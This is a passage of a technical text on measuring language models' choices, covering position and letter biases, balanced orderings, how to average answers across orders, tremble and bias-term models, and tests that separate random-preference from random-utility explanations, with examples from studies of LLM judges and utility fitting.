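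Another way to save queries is to show each question only once and balance the orders across questions. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers written to suit different cultural regions, and used Latin squares to order the answers. With no position effect, each region's answer would receive 10% of its selections in each position. For nine of the ten regions, the answer received more than 10% of its selections when listed first. The Eastern European answer, for example, received 15.5% of its selections when listed first and 6.4% when listed eighth.

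Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible and credit the design with keeping them low. But a Latin square can only spread a position effect equally among the options, without making a model less inclined to pick the first one. Their design supports comparisons between regions over the whole benchmark, but it can't show how order affected a model's choice on any single dilemma, because each model saw each dilemma in only one order.

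#### Random order

Drawing a new random order for every query is the easiest design to program, and it is usually only slightly less precise than using each order equally often. In the opening example, the model picked the poem 80% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second. With 100 answers, the standard error of the average is 4.6 percentage points if the order is random and 4.5 if each order appears exactly 50 times. Exact balance matters more when position has a stronger effect on the choice. For a model that always picks the first option, the standard error is 5 points with random orders and zero with exact balance.

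*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a similarly small difference in practice. Language models graded texts by choosing a score from a list, which the experimenters shuffled in ten ways. Balanced and random orders gave almost identical agreement with human graders. A fixed order did clearly worse only for strongly biased models, and about three orders gave most of the improvement.

Shuffling sometimes has no visible effect. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had GPT-4o mini write an argument for a given opinion, then identify that opinion from the argument by choosing among five options. It recovered the original opinion 57.0% of the time with the options in the default order, 58.4% in reverse order and 56.9% averaged over five shuffled orders. As with JEV's average lean, an unchanged overall rate can hide order effects that cancel, so experiments that randomize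 option order should record the order used for every query.

#### Letters and wordings

With three options, nine presentations cover every combination of position and letter for every option. If position and letter effects simply add, three presentations are enough:

- A: poem, B: bug, C: summary
- C: bug, A: summary, B: poem
- B: summary, C: poem, A: bug

Each task appears once in every position and once under every letter, and each letter appears once in every position. The three prompts provide six independent log-odds, just enough to estimate two preferences, two position effects and two letter effects. This leaves no data to check whether the effects add, so the larger design is safer for a first experiment.

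Wordings need different treatment because no complete list of them exists. The experimenter can treat the chosen wordings as a sample of all possible wordings, but the size of that sample limits precision. If the log-odds of a choice vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over four wordings has a standard error of at least 0.25, however many answers each wording receives. Using sixteen wordings lowers that minimum to 0.125.

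Each wording should appear in every arrangement of order and letters, since position effects also vary with wording. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. Testing every pair with five wordings and four arrangements takes 24,500 prompts, or 490,000 answers at 20 per prompt. Assigning each pair one random wording and using all four arrangements reduces the number of prompts to 4,900, but the experimenter can then compare wordings only across pairs, not within one pair.

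This step is still needed when utilities correlate strongly across wordings, because a correlation can miss changes in choice rates. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to language models' choices between outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. They varied the language, punctuation, question phrasing and labels (including Red and Blue, and Alpha and Beta). In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. But if a new wording doubled every difference in utility, the correlation would still be perfect, while a 70% choice rate would become 84%.

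### Averaging is a modelling choice

After collecting answers in both orders, the experimenter has to combine them. The two obvious methods, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds, can give very different results.

#### The half-difference formula

Let d be the log-odds of choosing x over y without any position effect, and let b be a lean towards the first option. The log-odds of choosing x are then

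x listed first: L₁ = d + b

x listed second: L₂ = d − b

Adding the two equations cancels the lean, and subtracting them cancels the preference:

d = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and b = (L₁ − L₂)/2

Buchanan and Foster use the same correction, but write it in terms of the letters. Let Δu be the log-odds of A over B when x is A, and Δu′ the log-odds of A over B after the swap, when y is A. Swapping reverses the preference but leaves the lean as it was, so Δu = d + b and Δu′ = −d + b. The preference is therefore half the difference:

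d = (Δu − Δu′)/2

The formula requires each pair to have the same lean in both orders, but the lean can differ between pairs. It would therefore remove the false persona mixture described earlier, where the two log-odds of a over c were 6 and −2, because their average is the true value, 2.

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to longer lists. Suppose the log-probability of option i in position j is cᵢ + bⱼ, minus a constant that is the same for every option in that list. Over a full set of rotations, each option appears once in each position, so position adds the same total to every option's log-probability. Averaging the log-probabilities, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one therefore recovers the preferences exactly, whereas averaging the probabilities does not.

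#### A lean and a tremble

The formula gives the wrong answer if position acts as a tremble. The table compares two choosers. The first has true log-odds of 1 for an option and a bias of 2 towards the first position. The second prefers its option 90% of the time, but half its answers ignore that preference and pick whichever option comes first.

| | Lean | Tremble |
|---|---|---|
| Option listed first | 0.953 | 0.95 |
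| Option listed second | 0.269 | 0.45 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.611 | 0.70 |
| Average of the log-odds, as a probability | **0.731** | 0.80 |
| Average probability, corrected for a tremble | 0.85 | **0.90** |
| True choice rate | 0.731 | 0.90 |

The last correction recovers the true rate p when a share t of answers are trembles. Each option comes first half the time, so the average over both orders is (1 − t)p + t/2, which gives p = (average − t/2)/(1 − t). Here t is the gap between the two orders, 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so p is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.90. As before, t equals the gap only if every tremble goes to the same position.

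Averaging the probabilities without a correction moves the rate towards 50% in both columns, so a balanced design still makes preferences look weaker than they are.

#### How much averaging weakens a preference

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculate how much sensitivity is lost by averaging over both orders when a language-model judge has a constant bias toward one position. The judge decides which of two responses is better, and its sensitivity is how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality. If it picks the first of two equally good responses with probability q, averaging multiplies its sensitivity to small differences by 4q(1 − q). This factor is 1 when q is 50% and 0.36 when q is 90%.

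The prediction held up well in real data. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect on one set of prompts, then measured its sensitivity on another set with and without a correction for position. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses correlated at 0.99. Averaging over both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its corrected sensitivity and gemma-3n-E4B with 71%. When another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, saw the same responses in both orders, it picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments. If it did the same for equally good responses, averaging would leave less than 4% of its sensitivity.

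Averaging also shrinks log-odds unevenly. With a lean of 2, averaging the probabilities turns log-odds of 1 into 0.45 and log-odds of 2 into 1.05. If a random-utility chooser has Gumbel noise and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the log-odds for the two adjacent pairs should add up to the log-odds for the outer pair. After averaging, they add up to 0.90 instead of 1.05, so a test of additivity would reject the correct model if the sample were large enough. Cai and colleagues make the general point that, with a lean, usually no single set of scores fits the averaged probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds after averaging, as noted earlier.

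With a tremble, averaging can hide a failure of the triangle condition. The circular chooser from the opening section has a triangle sum of 2.4. If it instead picks the first position in half its answers, each averaged rate falls from 80% to 65% and the sum falls to 1.95, which random preference allows.

#### Choosing the right average

The data from each order, before averaging, can show which kind of position effect is present. The gap between the two orders is the same for every pair in log-odds if the effect is a constant lean, and in probability if it is a constant tremble. The next table compares a lean of 1.10 with a 50% tremble to the first position.

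| True rate | Lean: first, second | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Tremble: first, second | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75%, 25% | 50 | 2.2 | 75%, 25% | 50 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 96.4%, 75% | 21 | 2.2 | 95%, 45% | 50 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99.7%, 97.1% | 3 | 2.2 | 99.5%, 49.5% | 50 | 5.3 |

The tremble and the lean produce identical choice rates on the even pair but very different rates on the clearest one. The check therefore needs some pairs with an obvious winner, even though these pairs provide little information about the choice models themselves. Smaller trembles take more data to detect. With a 5% tremble, the obvious winner gets 94% of choices when listed second, compared with 98.9% under a lean that has the same effect on even pairs. Two hundred answers with the winner listed second are usually enough to distinguish the two.

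Counting how often position decides the winner is a weaker check. Buchanan and Foster found that position never decided the winner when one portfolio was better in both return and risk, but any tremble below 50% would give the same result if the preference were strong enough. Their comparison of leans across difficulty groups is more informative, and supports a constant lean for Llama 3.1 70B but not for the two Gemma models.

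Two precautions make the check more reliable. First, half the answers should be used to sort the pairs by strength of preference and the other half to measure the gaps, because a chance run of answers can otherwise affect both. Second, log-odds should come from token probabilities where these are available, because estimates from sampled answers can be infinite, as when a model picks x in all 20 answers. Adding half an answer to each option's count gives 3.7 in that case, but this figure depends mostly on the number of answers collected.

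If the gap is not constant on either scale, the experimenter should analyse each order separately. If the check is inconclusive, comparing the choice models under both corrections is worthwhile, because a result that holds with only one correction depends on an untested assumption about position.

### Order effects as a sign of indifference

Averaging the probabilities would need no correction if a model let position decide only when it had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering A or B, usually ten times in each order, then pooled the counts and fitted a random-utility model with normally distributed noise. In their view, a model that always answers A, whichever outcome A stands for, is expressing indifference, so pooling correctly records an even split.

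Part of their evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to answers from both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also found that, on individual pairs where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no confident preference, GPT-4o often favoured A and Claude strongly favoured B.

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. When the experimenters raised the money to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. Its choices responded sensibly to the amount, and it followed the letter only at $3,000.

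#### A constant lean fits the same evidence

A constant lean also decides only the close pairs. The table shows a chooser with a lean of 5 towards the letter A.

| Money offered instead of the car | Preference for the money (log-odds) | Money chosen when it is A | Money chosen when it is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −10 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| $3,000 | 1 | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| $10,000 | 12 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

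A small sample from this chooser would probably look just like GPT-4o's answers, even though the chooser prefers $3,000 to the car. Without the lean, it would take the money 73% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives 51% and almost erases this preference, while averaging the log-odds recovers it.

The better predictions from averaging over both orders don't show that a model is indifferent when it picks the same letter in both orders, either. Averaging removes much of the distortion from a constant bias toward one letter, so it should improve the fit whether or not the model is indifferent. A fairer comparison would fit the unaveraged answers with a utility for each outcome and a constant bias, then test whether treating order-driven answers as ties predicts new choices any better.

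The explanation may also differ between models. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B behaved more as a constant lean predicts. Gemma 4 leaned far more when the portfolios were identical than when they differed, which is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues describe.

#### Tests that could separate the explanations

One way to distinguish indifference from a constant lean toward A is to test amounts just outside the range where order decides the answer. Suppose GPT-4o picks $4,500 over the car in both orders. If the model favors A only when it is indifferent, swapping the options should no longer affect the log-odds. If it has a constant lean, the log-odds of choosing the money should still be higher when the money is A, by twice the lean. This test needs token probabilities or many answers, since both choice rates may be close to 100%.

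A constant lean b determines the answer whenever the preference is between −b and b, so that range is always 2b wide in log-odds, but its width in dollars depends on how quickly the preference changes with money. With a lean of 5, the range is $2,000 wide if each extra $100 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and $1,000 wide if each adds 1. The experimenter can repeat the measurement with other goods, such as a holiday or a computer, and estimate the effect of money from amounts outside the range. If the ranges are wider than the lean predicts, particularly for goods that are hard to compare, the model may be treating a range of amounts as equally good.

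A third test adds an explicit "no preference" answer. If the model's choice of letter expresses indifference, the model should switch to this answer on pairs where its choice used to depend on order, and its remaining choices should depend much less on order. Placebo pairs, in which both options are identical, should come first, because a model that doesn't choose "no preference" there is unlikely to use it properly elsewhere. The new answer also needs to appear in every position, since its place in the list can affect how often the model chooses it.

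Denney and DiGiuseppe's experiment with JEV comes close to this test. JEV could answer that two texts were equal, yet reversing their order still sometimes changed which one won, so being unable to report a tie can't explain all of those order effects. Chat models choosing between outcomes could behave differently.

### What an even split can mean

An average of 50% can have several causes, even setting aside any dispute over indifference. The table shows four choosers facing the same choice between money and a car.

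| Chooser | Money chosen when it is A | Money chosen when it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, and answers A when indifferent | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers A whatever the options are | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Half its personas want the money, half want the car | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Indifferent, and guesses evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pooling the orders makes all four choosers look alike. A random-utility model fitted to the pooled data gives the money and the car equal utility for each one, although none of the third chooser's personas is indifferent between them.

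Splitting the answers by order separates the first two choosers from the third, because opposed personas each keep choosing their preferred outcome when it moves to another letter. A pair with a clear winner then separates the first two, because the indifferent chooser picks the winner in both orders while the other still answers A.

The last two choosers can't be told apart from single answers if neither has a lean, but a moderate lean can help to distinguish them. With a lean of 2 in log-odds towards A, an indifferent chooser picks the money 88% of the time when it is A and 12% when it is B. If instead one persona prefers the money and the other the car, each with log-odds of 4, and both have the same lean, the mixture picks the money 56% of the time when it is A and 44% when it is B. The gap is smaller because the lean changes the choice probabilities less when preferences are strong.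 A pair with an even average and an unusually small order gap is therefore a good candidate for opposed personas.

The lean might also be weaker on that pair. The experimenter can check this with the shared-opening test described earlier, by combining the car-or-money question with another question on which the two suspected personas should disagree.

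## Adding a tremble, and choosing which kind

A tremble is the simplest way to add errors to a choice model. Researchers developed it for people, and usually assumed that a person who trembles is equally likely to pick either option. A language model that defaults to one position or letter needs a different tremble, with an extra parameter that can't be estimated from swapped pairs alone. The tremble rate should also come from data outside the main test, because a model whose tremble rate can vary freely between pairs will fit almost any result. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

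### Trembles in research on people

Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, compared theories of choice under risk using a model of errors. In the model, each person has one preference but sometimes picks the less preferred option, with the same probability for every person and every question. Earlier tests usually counted the answers that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Harless and Camerer instead calculated the probability of all the answers under each theory, and did this for 23 data sets. According to Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, their method also let them reject this model of errors, whichever theory of preference they combined it with.

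The word "tremble" suggests a slip of the hand. Birnbaum (2013) points out in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* that people can also misread a problem or misremember what they decided. Loomes and colleagues meant a lapse of concentration that leads a person to pick either option with equal probability. With that definition, a tremble rate of t produces the less preferred option in t/2 of answers, so a 5% error rate in Harless and Camerer's sense is a 10% tremble rate.

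The random-preference model with a tremble fitted their data best, but adding a tremble also improved the model that adds noise to a fixed utility, as Braga reports. Trembles became rarer as participants gained experience. A language model gains no experience across separate queries, so its tremble rate should stay the same across them, but it could change during one long conversation.

### Why random preference needs a tremble

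Researchers usually fit choice models by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. If the answers are independent, the probability of the data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. If every ordering respects dominance, a dominated choice has probability zero. One such choice among 1,000 answers makes the product zero, however well the model predicts the other 999.

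The data in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) covered 40 pairs of lotteries, including four in which one lottery dominated the other. Under random preference, the dominating lottery is chosen with a probability of exactly 1, so the paper used the standard fix of adding a tremble. It also added a tremble to the four competing random-utility models to keep the comparison fair.

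A random-preference model must include a tremble when it is applied to language models, because the softmax rule gives every token a probability above zero. A language model that samples from the full distribution will eventually pick a dominated option. An experimenter who reads the token probabilities directly will see a positive probability on the dominated option in the first pair that contains one.

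Once random preference includes a tremble, a dominated choice no longer refutes it, but the rates of dominated choices across pairs can still distinguish it from random utility. With an even-handed tremble of 10%, random preference predicts dominated choices in 5% of answers on every dominated pair. Random utility with Gumbel noise predicts 38% when the utilities differ by 0.5 and 5% when they differ by 3. The experimenter therefore needs dominated pairs with both small and large differences in value.

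### Why an even guess can't represent a letter habit

Let p be the probability that the chooser's preference favours the poem over the bug. With an even-handed tremble, the poem's choice rate is

(1 − t)p + t/2

The formula has no term for order, so it gives the same rate whether the poem comes first or second. No value of t can reproduce the opening example, where the rates were 80% and 60%.

This tremble can give a plausible estimate even when the model favors one position. Suppose a model picks the dominated option in 10 of 100 answers when it comes first and in none of 100 when it comes second. The even-handed tremble fits best at t = 0.1 and predicts five dominated choices in each order. That matches the observed total, but a tremble that always picks the first option makes the same 200 answers about 1,300 times as probable.

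### The position-driven tremble

A position-driven tremble has two parameters. The rate t is the probability that an answer ignores the preference, and q is the probability that such an answer goes to the first option. The poem's choice rates are then

poem listed first: F = (1 − t)p + tq

poem listed second: S = (1 − t)p + t(1 − q)

Setting q to one half gives the even-handed tremble again. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the preference:

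F − S = t(2q − 1)

A swapped pair therefore gives only the product of t and 2q − 1. Frequent trembles with a slight bias can produce the same gap as rare trembles that all go to one slot. More swapped pairs don't separate t from q, because each pair adds two rates and a new unknown preference, and every gap measures the same product. The table shows three sets of values that all produce the 80% and 60% in the opening example.

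| Tremble rate t | Trembles going to the first option, q | True preference for the poem, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 100% |

The data are the same in every row, but the chooser could be a mixture of personas, a quarter of whom prefer the bug, or a single character who always prefers the poem and often trembles.

#### Separating the rate from the direction

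If every ordering respects dominance, any choice of a dominated option must be a tremble, so dominated pairs allow t and q to be estimated separately. The model picks the dominated option with probability tq when it comes first and t(1 − q) when it comes second. The two rates sum to t, and the first rate divided by that sum is q. With the values in the table's middle row, the rates would be 30% and 10%.

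This method assumes that trembles are as common on dominated pairs as on the pairs of interest. If they are more common on close pairs, as position-driven choices were in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the estimate of t from dominated pairs will be too low for close pairs, and the corrected preference will be too close to one half.

Placebo pairs avoid that contrast in value, but what they measure depends on how the model breaks ties. If the model chooses evenly between identical options when it doesn't tremble, the first option wins at a rate of ½ + t(q − ½), so the experimenter can again estimate only the product of t and 2q − 1. If the model instead follows its position habit whenever it has no preference, the first option wins at a rate of q. The experimenter can then estimate q from the placebo pairs and calculate t from the gap in the swapped pairs.

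Without either kind of pair, the experimenter has to assume a value for q. If the first slot is favoured, assuming q = 1 gives the smallest tremble rate that fits the gap, and so the smallest correction. The experimenter can test this assumption with a few pairs in which one option obviously dominates the other, because if q = 1, the dominated option should never be chosen when it is listed second.

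The position-driven tremble can also make a chooser pick the less preferred option in more than half of its answers, which even guesses can't do. If t is 0.6 and q is 1, the chooser picks the less preferred option 60% of the time when that option comes first. Software written for human experiments may cap the error rate at one half, so the experimenter should apply that cap only to the average over both orders.

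### Extra types and tied orderings

In a persona mixture, the tremble can be represented by adding two types to the orderings, "always first" and "always second". Their combined weight is t, and the share of that weight on "always first" is q. If A always labels the first option, "always first" and "always A" predict the same choices, so the experimenter must cross order with lettering to tell them apart.

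Even that design doesn't recover every weight. Suppose the mixture includes "always first", "always second", "always A" and "always B". Swapped pairs identify the difference between the first two weights and the difference between the last two, and dominated pairs identify the total of all four. Lowering both position weights by one percentage point and raising both letter weights by one point changes none of these quantities, so the experimenter can't determine the four weights without leaving out at least one type.

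We also can't tell from single answers whether "always A" is a tremble or a persona. A tremble occurs independently on each answer, while an "always A" persona would give A throughout a conversation. The persona is an example of the lean that differs between conversations, which the letter-by-letter correlations described earlier can detect.

Another approach is to allow ties. In the random-preference model that Braga uses, the drawn ordering may rank two options equally, and the chooser then picks each with probability one half. For a language model, position can break the tie instead. The tremble rate on each pair is then the share of personas indifferent between its two options.

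Extra "always first" types produce the same gap on every pair, including dominated ones, while tied orderings produce no gap on a dominated pair because no persona is indifferent between its two options. A persona indifferent between a and b and between b and c must also be indifferent between a and c. If 70% of personas tie the first pair and 80% tie the second, at least half must therefore tie the third.

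Gemma 4's results in the portfolio experiment fit ties better than a constant tremble. If its non-trembling answers split evenly on placebo menus, t would have to be close to 1 to produce its extreme position lean on them. Position would then decide nearly every real choice as well, but it decided only 4% of Gemma 4's choices between higher return and lower risk. A rule that uses position only, or almost only, to break ties can produce both results.

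### What a balanced tremble does to the signatures

When both orders appear equally often, the trembles split evenly between the options whatever the value of q. The averaged choice rate M then satisfies

M − ½ = (1 − t)(p − ½)

A tremble with the same rate on every pair therefore shrinks every choice probability towards one half by the same factor. It never changes which of two probabilities is larger, so strong stochastic transitivity holds after trembling exactly when it held before. But the tremble makes a violation harder to detect. If t is 0.5, the violation is half as large, and the experimenter needs about four times as many answers to detect it.

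In the test that scales down the winning chances, a common tremble also leaves equal rates equal and shrinks any movement towards one half.

The triangle condition is less robust because it compares a sum with a fixed limit. Let T be the sum of the three true rates around the cycle. The averaged rates sum to (1 − t)T + 1.5t. In a perfect cycle, where the model always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, T is 3. The averaged sum is then 3 − 1.5t, which falls to the limit of 2 when t reaches two thirds. Weaker cycles fall to the limit at lower tremble rates.

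| True rates around the cycle | True sum T | Tremble rate that hides the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.0 | 67% |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 2.4 | 44% |
| 90%, 90%, 40% | 2.2 | 29% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 2.1 | 17% |

An experimenter who knows t can restore the test by lowering the limit. Random preference limits the true sum to 2, so it limits the averaged sum to 2 − t/2. With a tremble rate of 0.5, the limit becomes 1.75, and the 80% cycle, whose averaged sum is 1.95, fails again. If t is overestimated, the limit is too low and the test can reject a real mixture of orderings, so the test should allow for the uncertainty in t.

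### True-and-error models

All these corrections need a reliable tremble rate. One way to estimate it is to repeat the question. In Birnbaum's true-and-error models, people may change their true preference between blocks of questions but keep it within a block, so if a person gives two different answers to the same question within a block, at least one must be an error.

Suppose the true preference is for B in a share p of blocks, and each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. The probabilities for two answers to the same question are

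B both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

A both times: (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

A then B: e(1 − e)

B then A: e(1 − e)

The share of blocks with different answers is therefore 2e(1 − e), which determines e without any assumption about p. In one of Birnbaum's examples, a person picks A both times in 30% of blocks, B both times in 50%, and each mixed pattern in 10%. These figures imply an error rate of 11% and a true preference for B in 63% of blocks. If all the answers were independent, the person would pick B both times in only 36% of blocks.

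The model requires the two mixed patterns to be equally common, so a person who switches from A to B much more often than from B to A refutes it.

#### Swapping the repeated question

Birnbaum suggests that the two versions of a question may differ only in which button expresses which preference. For a language model, the natural equivalent is to swap the options, but a position habit then makes one of the two mixed patterns more common than the other. This difference would count against Birnbaum's simplest model, but it helps the experimenter measure the position-driven tremble.

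Let u = tq be the chance of trembling to the first slot, and v = t(1 − q) the chance of trembling to the second. If one persona answers both versions and the trembles are independent, the poem wins when listed first but loses when listed second with probability u(1 − v), and the reverse happens with probability v(1 − u). These two equations determine u and v, and therefore t and q, without using dominated pairs.

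The three choosers in the earlier table, which single answers couldn't separate, now differ in how often the poem wins only when listed second. This happens in 0% of cases for the first chooser, 7% for the second and 12% for the third. The two versions should go in separate copies of a conversation that share an opening, as in the earlier test for personas.

The method works only if the opening fixes the persona. If each answer draws a new ordering, the answers are independent, and the poem wins when listed second but loses when listed first in (1 − 0.8) × 0.6 = 12% of cases. That matches the third chooser, so the analysis would yield one fixed preference and a tremble rate of 60%, even if the answers came from a real mixture. A high estimated tremble rate can therefore mean that personas change between answers.

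A fixed order can also make a model with a single error rate fit badly. If A always comes first and every tremble selects the first option, a persona that prefers A never makes an error, while one that prefers B errs at rate t. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, used two error rates for each problem in a study of 220 people who answered every question four times. The second rate could account for a language model's habit of choosing the first option, but swapping the options shows directly that position is the cause.

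#### The dispute over independence

True-and-error models belong to one side of a dispute about whether choice rates alone can test random preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober asked 18 people to choose 20 times between each pair of lotteries within three sets of five, and tested whether the choice rates satisfied the triangle condition. Their test assumed that repeated answers were independent and that choice probabilities stayed constant.

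Birnbaum objects that rates can satisfy the triangle condition even when every underlying preference is circular. In his example, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 8 of 20 blocks, and has the opposite cycle in the other 12. The three rates around the second cycle are 60% each and sum to 1.8, so the data satisfy the condition. *Individual true and error model* describes a similar mixture, split 66% to 34%, which also satisfies it, with a sum of 1.98. The three answers within each block show the cycles directly.

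Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the original analysis. They ran 540 standard tests of independence, which count how often a person's answer to one pair changes from one presentation to the next. About 3% rejected independence, no more than chance would produce. They also argued that the triangle condition doesn't require constant probabilities, because if the rates satisfy it at every moment, their average over time does too.

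Passing that test doesn't answer the whole objection, because a person who drew a new ordering at random for each block would pass it on every pair taken separately, even though their answers within a block would be strongly related. Birnbaum has more direct evidence from other experiments, in which 18 of 136 participants reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks at least once. If answers were independent, the chance of such a reversal between any two given blocks would be at most about one in a million.

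Both sides are partly right. Choice rates that clearly break the triangle condition count against every mixture of orderings, even if the orderings change over time, but satisfying the condition doesn't show that the orderings exist.

Regenwetter and his co-authors randomised the side of the screen on which each lottery appeared, which prevents a side habit from favouring one lottery on average. But if participants sometimes trembled to one side, averaging over the two sides would pull the choice rates towards one half and make the triangle condition easier to satisfy.

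Experimenters who study language models can choose which assumption to satisfy. Sending the same prompt in separate queries with unchanged settings gives independent answers, so tests on choice rates are statistically valid, but those rates can't show whether a persona's preferences are circular. Asking several questions after a shared opening lets experimenters analyze whole patterns of answers, provided that the persona lasts.

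### The danger of a separate tremble for every pair

Assuming the same tremble rate for every choice is convenient but may be wrong. Birnbaum recounts how Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) found one kind of cycle more often than its opposite and took this as evidence of truly circular preferences. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) replied that unequal error rates could produce the same imbalance, but their model had more parameters than the data could determine.

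A free tremble can explain the snack experiment's choice rates without several orderings. The rates of 84%, 58% and 61% fail strong stochastic transitivity, but a single fixed ranking (KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks) reproduces them exactly with even-handed tremble rates of 32%, 84% and 78%.

A separate tremble rate for each pair can fit any data in which the majority choices don't form a cycle. If M is the rate at which the majority option in a pair is chosen, averaged over the two orders, a tremble rate of 2(1 − M) for that pair fits M exactly. Letting q vary by pair as well fits the rate in each order. With 50 items and 1,225 pairs, the experimenter would then estimate 2,450 parameters from 2,450 rates, and strong stochastic transitivity could no longer distinguish the two choice models. A free tremble would remove the false mixture that a pair-specific lean created in the earlier example,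 but it would also remove a real one.

Repeated questions limit this freedom. In another of Birnbaum's constructed data sets, almost all the true preferences were circular and the error rate was about 10% on each of three pairs. When he fitted a model that allowed only transitive orderings and left the error rates free, the estimated rate on one pair rose to 50%, the highest value allowed, and the misfit statistic was 88. Fixing all three rates at the 10% implied by the repeated questions raised the statistic to 4,195. The model that allowed cycles had a misfit of about 2 in both cases. The transitive model failed either way, but with free error rates it could have passed if the sample had been smaller or the pattern weaker.

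An experimenter should therefore estimate the tremble rate from repeated or dominated pairs, then keep it within that estimate's margin of error when testing the choice models. If the rate clearly varies, the experimenter can let it depend on something measured in advance, such as the wording or the number of options, using far fewer parameters than there are pairs. A rate near 50% on only the pairs that a model would otherwise fail to fit suggests that the tremble is hiding the model's failure.

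## Adding an explicit bias term

A bias term adds a constant to the log-odds of the option in a given position or with a given letter label. The experimenter estimates it together with the preferences instead of averaging the effect away. The choice of questions and their order determine whether the data can separate bias from preference. A bias term is easy to add to a random-utility model. A random-preference model needs a matching term, and an experimenter who corrects only one model can favor the wrong model in the comparison. Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

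### Multiplying the strength of the first option

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, assigns every option x a strength S(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is S(x)/(S(x) + S(y)). With S(x) = exp(u(x)), this is the random-utility model with Gumbel noise.

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the model by multiplying the strength of the first-listed option by a constant k. When x comes first, its choice rate is

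kS(x) / (kS(x) + S(y))

The odds of x over y are then k × S(x)/S(y), and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of x = u(x) − u(y) + b, where b = log k

When y comes first, the model subtracts b instead. In the opening example, b is the lean of 0.49 found earlier, so k is 1.63. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the same kind of term for home advantage in sport.

Published versions of the bias term differ in sign and scale. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) attaches the constant to the second option, so its software would report −0.49 here. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) adds half of the coefficient to an option's log-odds in one order and subtracts half in the other, so the coefficient would be 0.98.

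A constant bias in percentage points would not work as well as one in log-odds. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a language model compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. *MEDit-Bench* attributes 17.7 points to coming first and 12.1 points to the quality of the AI edits. But 17.7 points can't apply to every pair, because an edit that would win 90% of the time without position bias would then win 107.7% of the time when listed first. In log-odds, the same figures give a bias of 0.80 towards the first video and a preference of 0.57 for the AI edit. The rates pool many pairs, so if the bias is constant across pairs, 0.80 can only understate it, because the bias barely changes the win rate when one video is strongly preferred.

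#### Estimating the lean from single answers

Counting how often the model picks the same slot in both orders avoids this understatement. If the experimenter collects one answer per pair in each order, with fresh noise each time and the same lean b on every pair, then "first both times" is e²ᵇ times as common as "second both times", whatever the preferences are. So b is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts.

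*BayesJudge* (2026) fits one position bias per judge to pairs of text summaries shown in both orders. Its estimates are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean the judge favours the summary shown second. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on one pair. The ratio formula gives −0.29, −1.16 and −3.34, which rank the judges the same way but are larger in magnitude. The two methods need not agree exactly because, among other differences, the counts leave out ties.

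Another quick check is how often swapping the order changes the winner. If noise is independent and there is no position effect, this rate can't exceed 50%. With a lean, it exceeds 50% on a pair only if the lean is larger than the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a rate of 78.8% for a Gemma judge, which implies a lean of at least 2.0 if the lean is constant.

Evidence on current models conflicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found it in all eight "typed decision models", which return a decision in a fixed format. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) estimated biases of up to 2.6 in absolute value, with signs that varied between judges, when four recent models, with reasoning switched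 off, compared student essays. A single constant adds one parameter, and its estimate will be near zero if there is no bias to capture.

Some apparent bias comes from the software around a model. Three of the models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* always return the first option when the probabilities are exactly 50/50. An experimenter who records only the returned option would count these ties as bias toward the first position.

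### Positions, letters and longer menus

For a longer menu, each option's utility gains one constant for its position and another for its letter:

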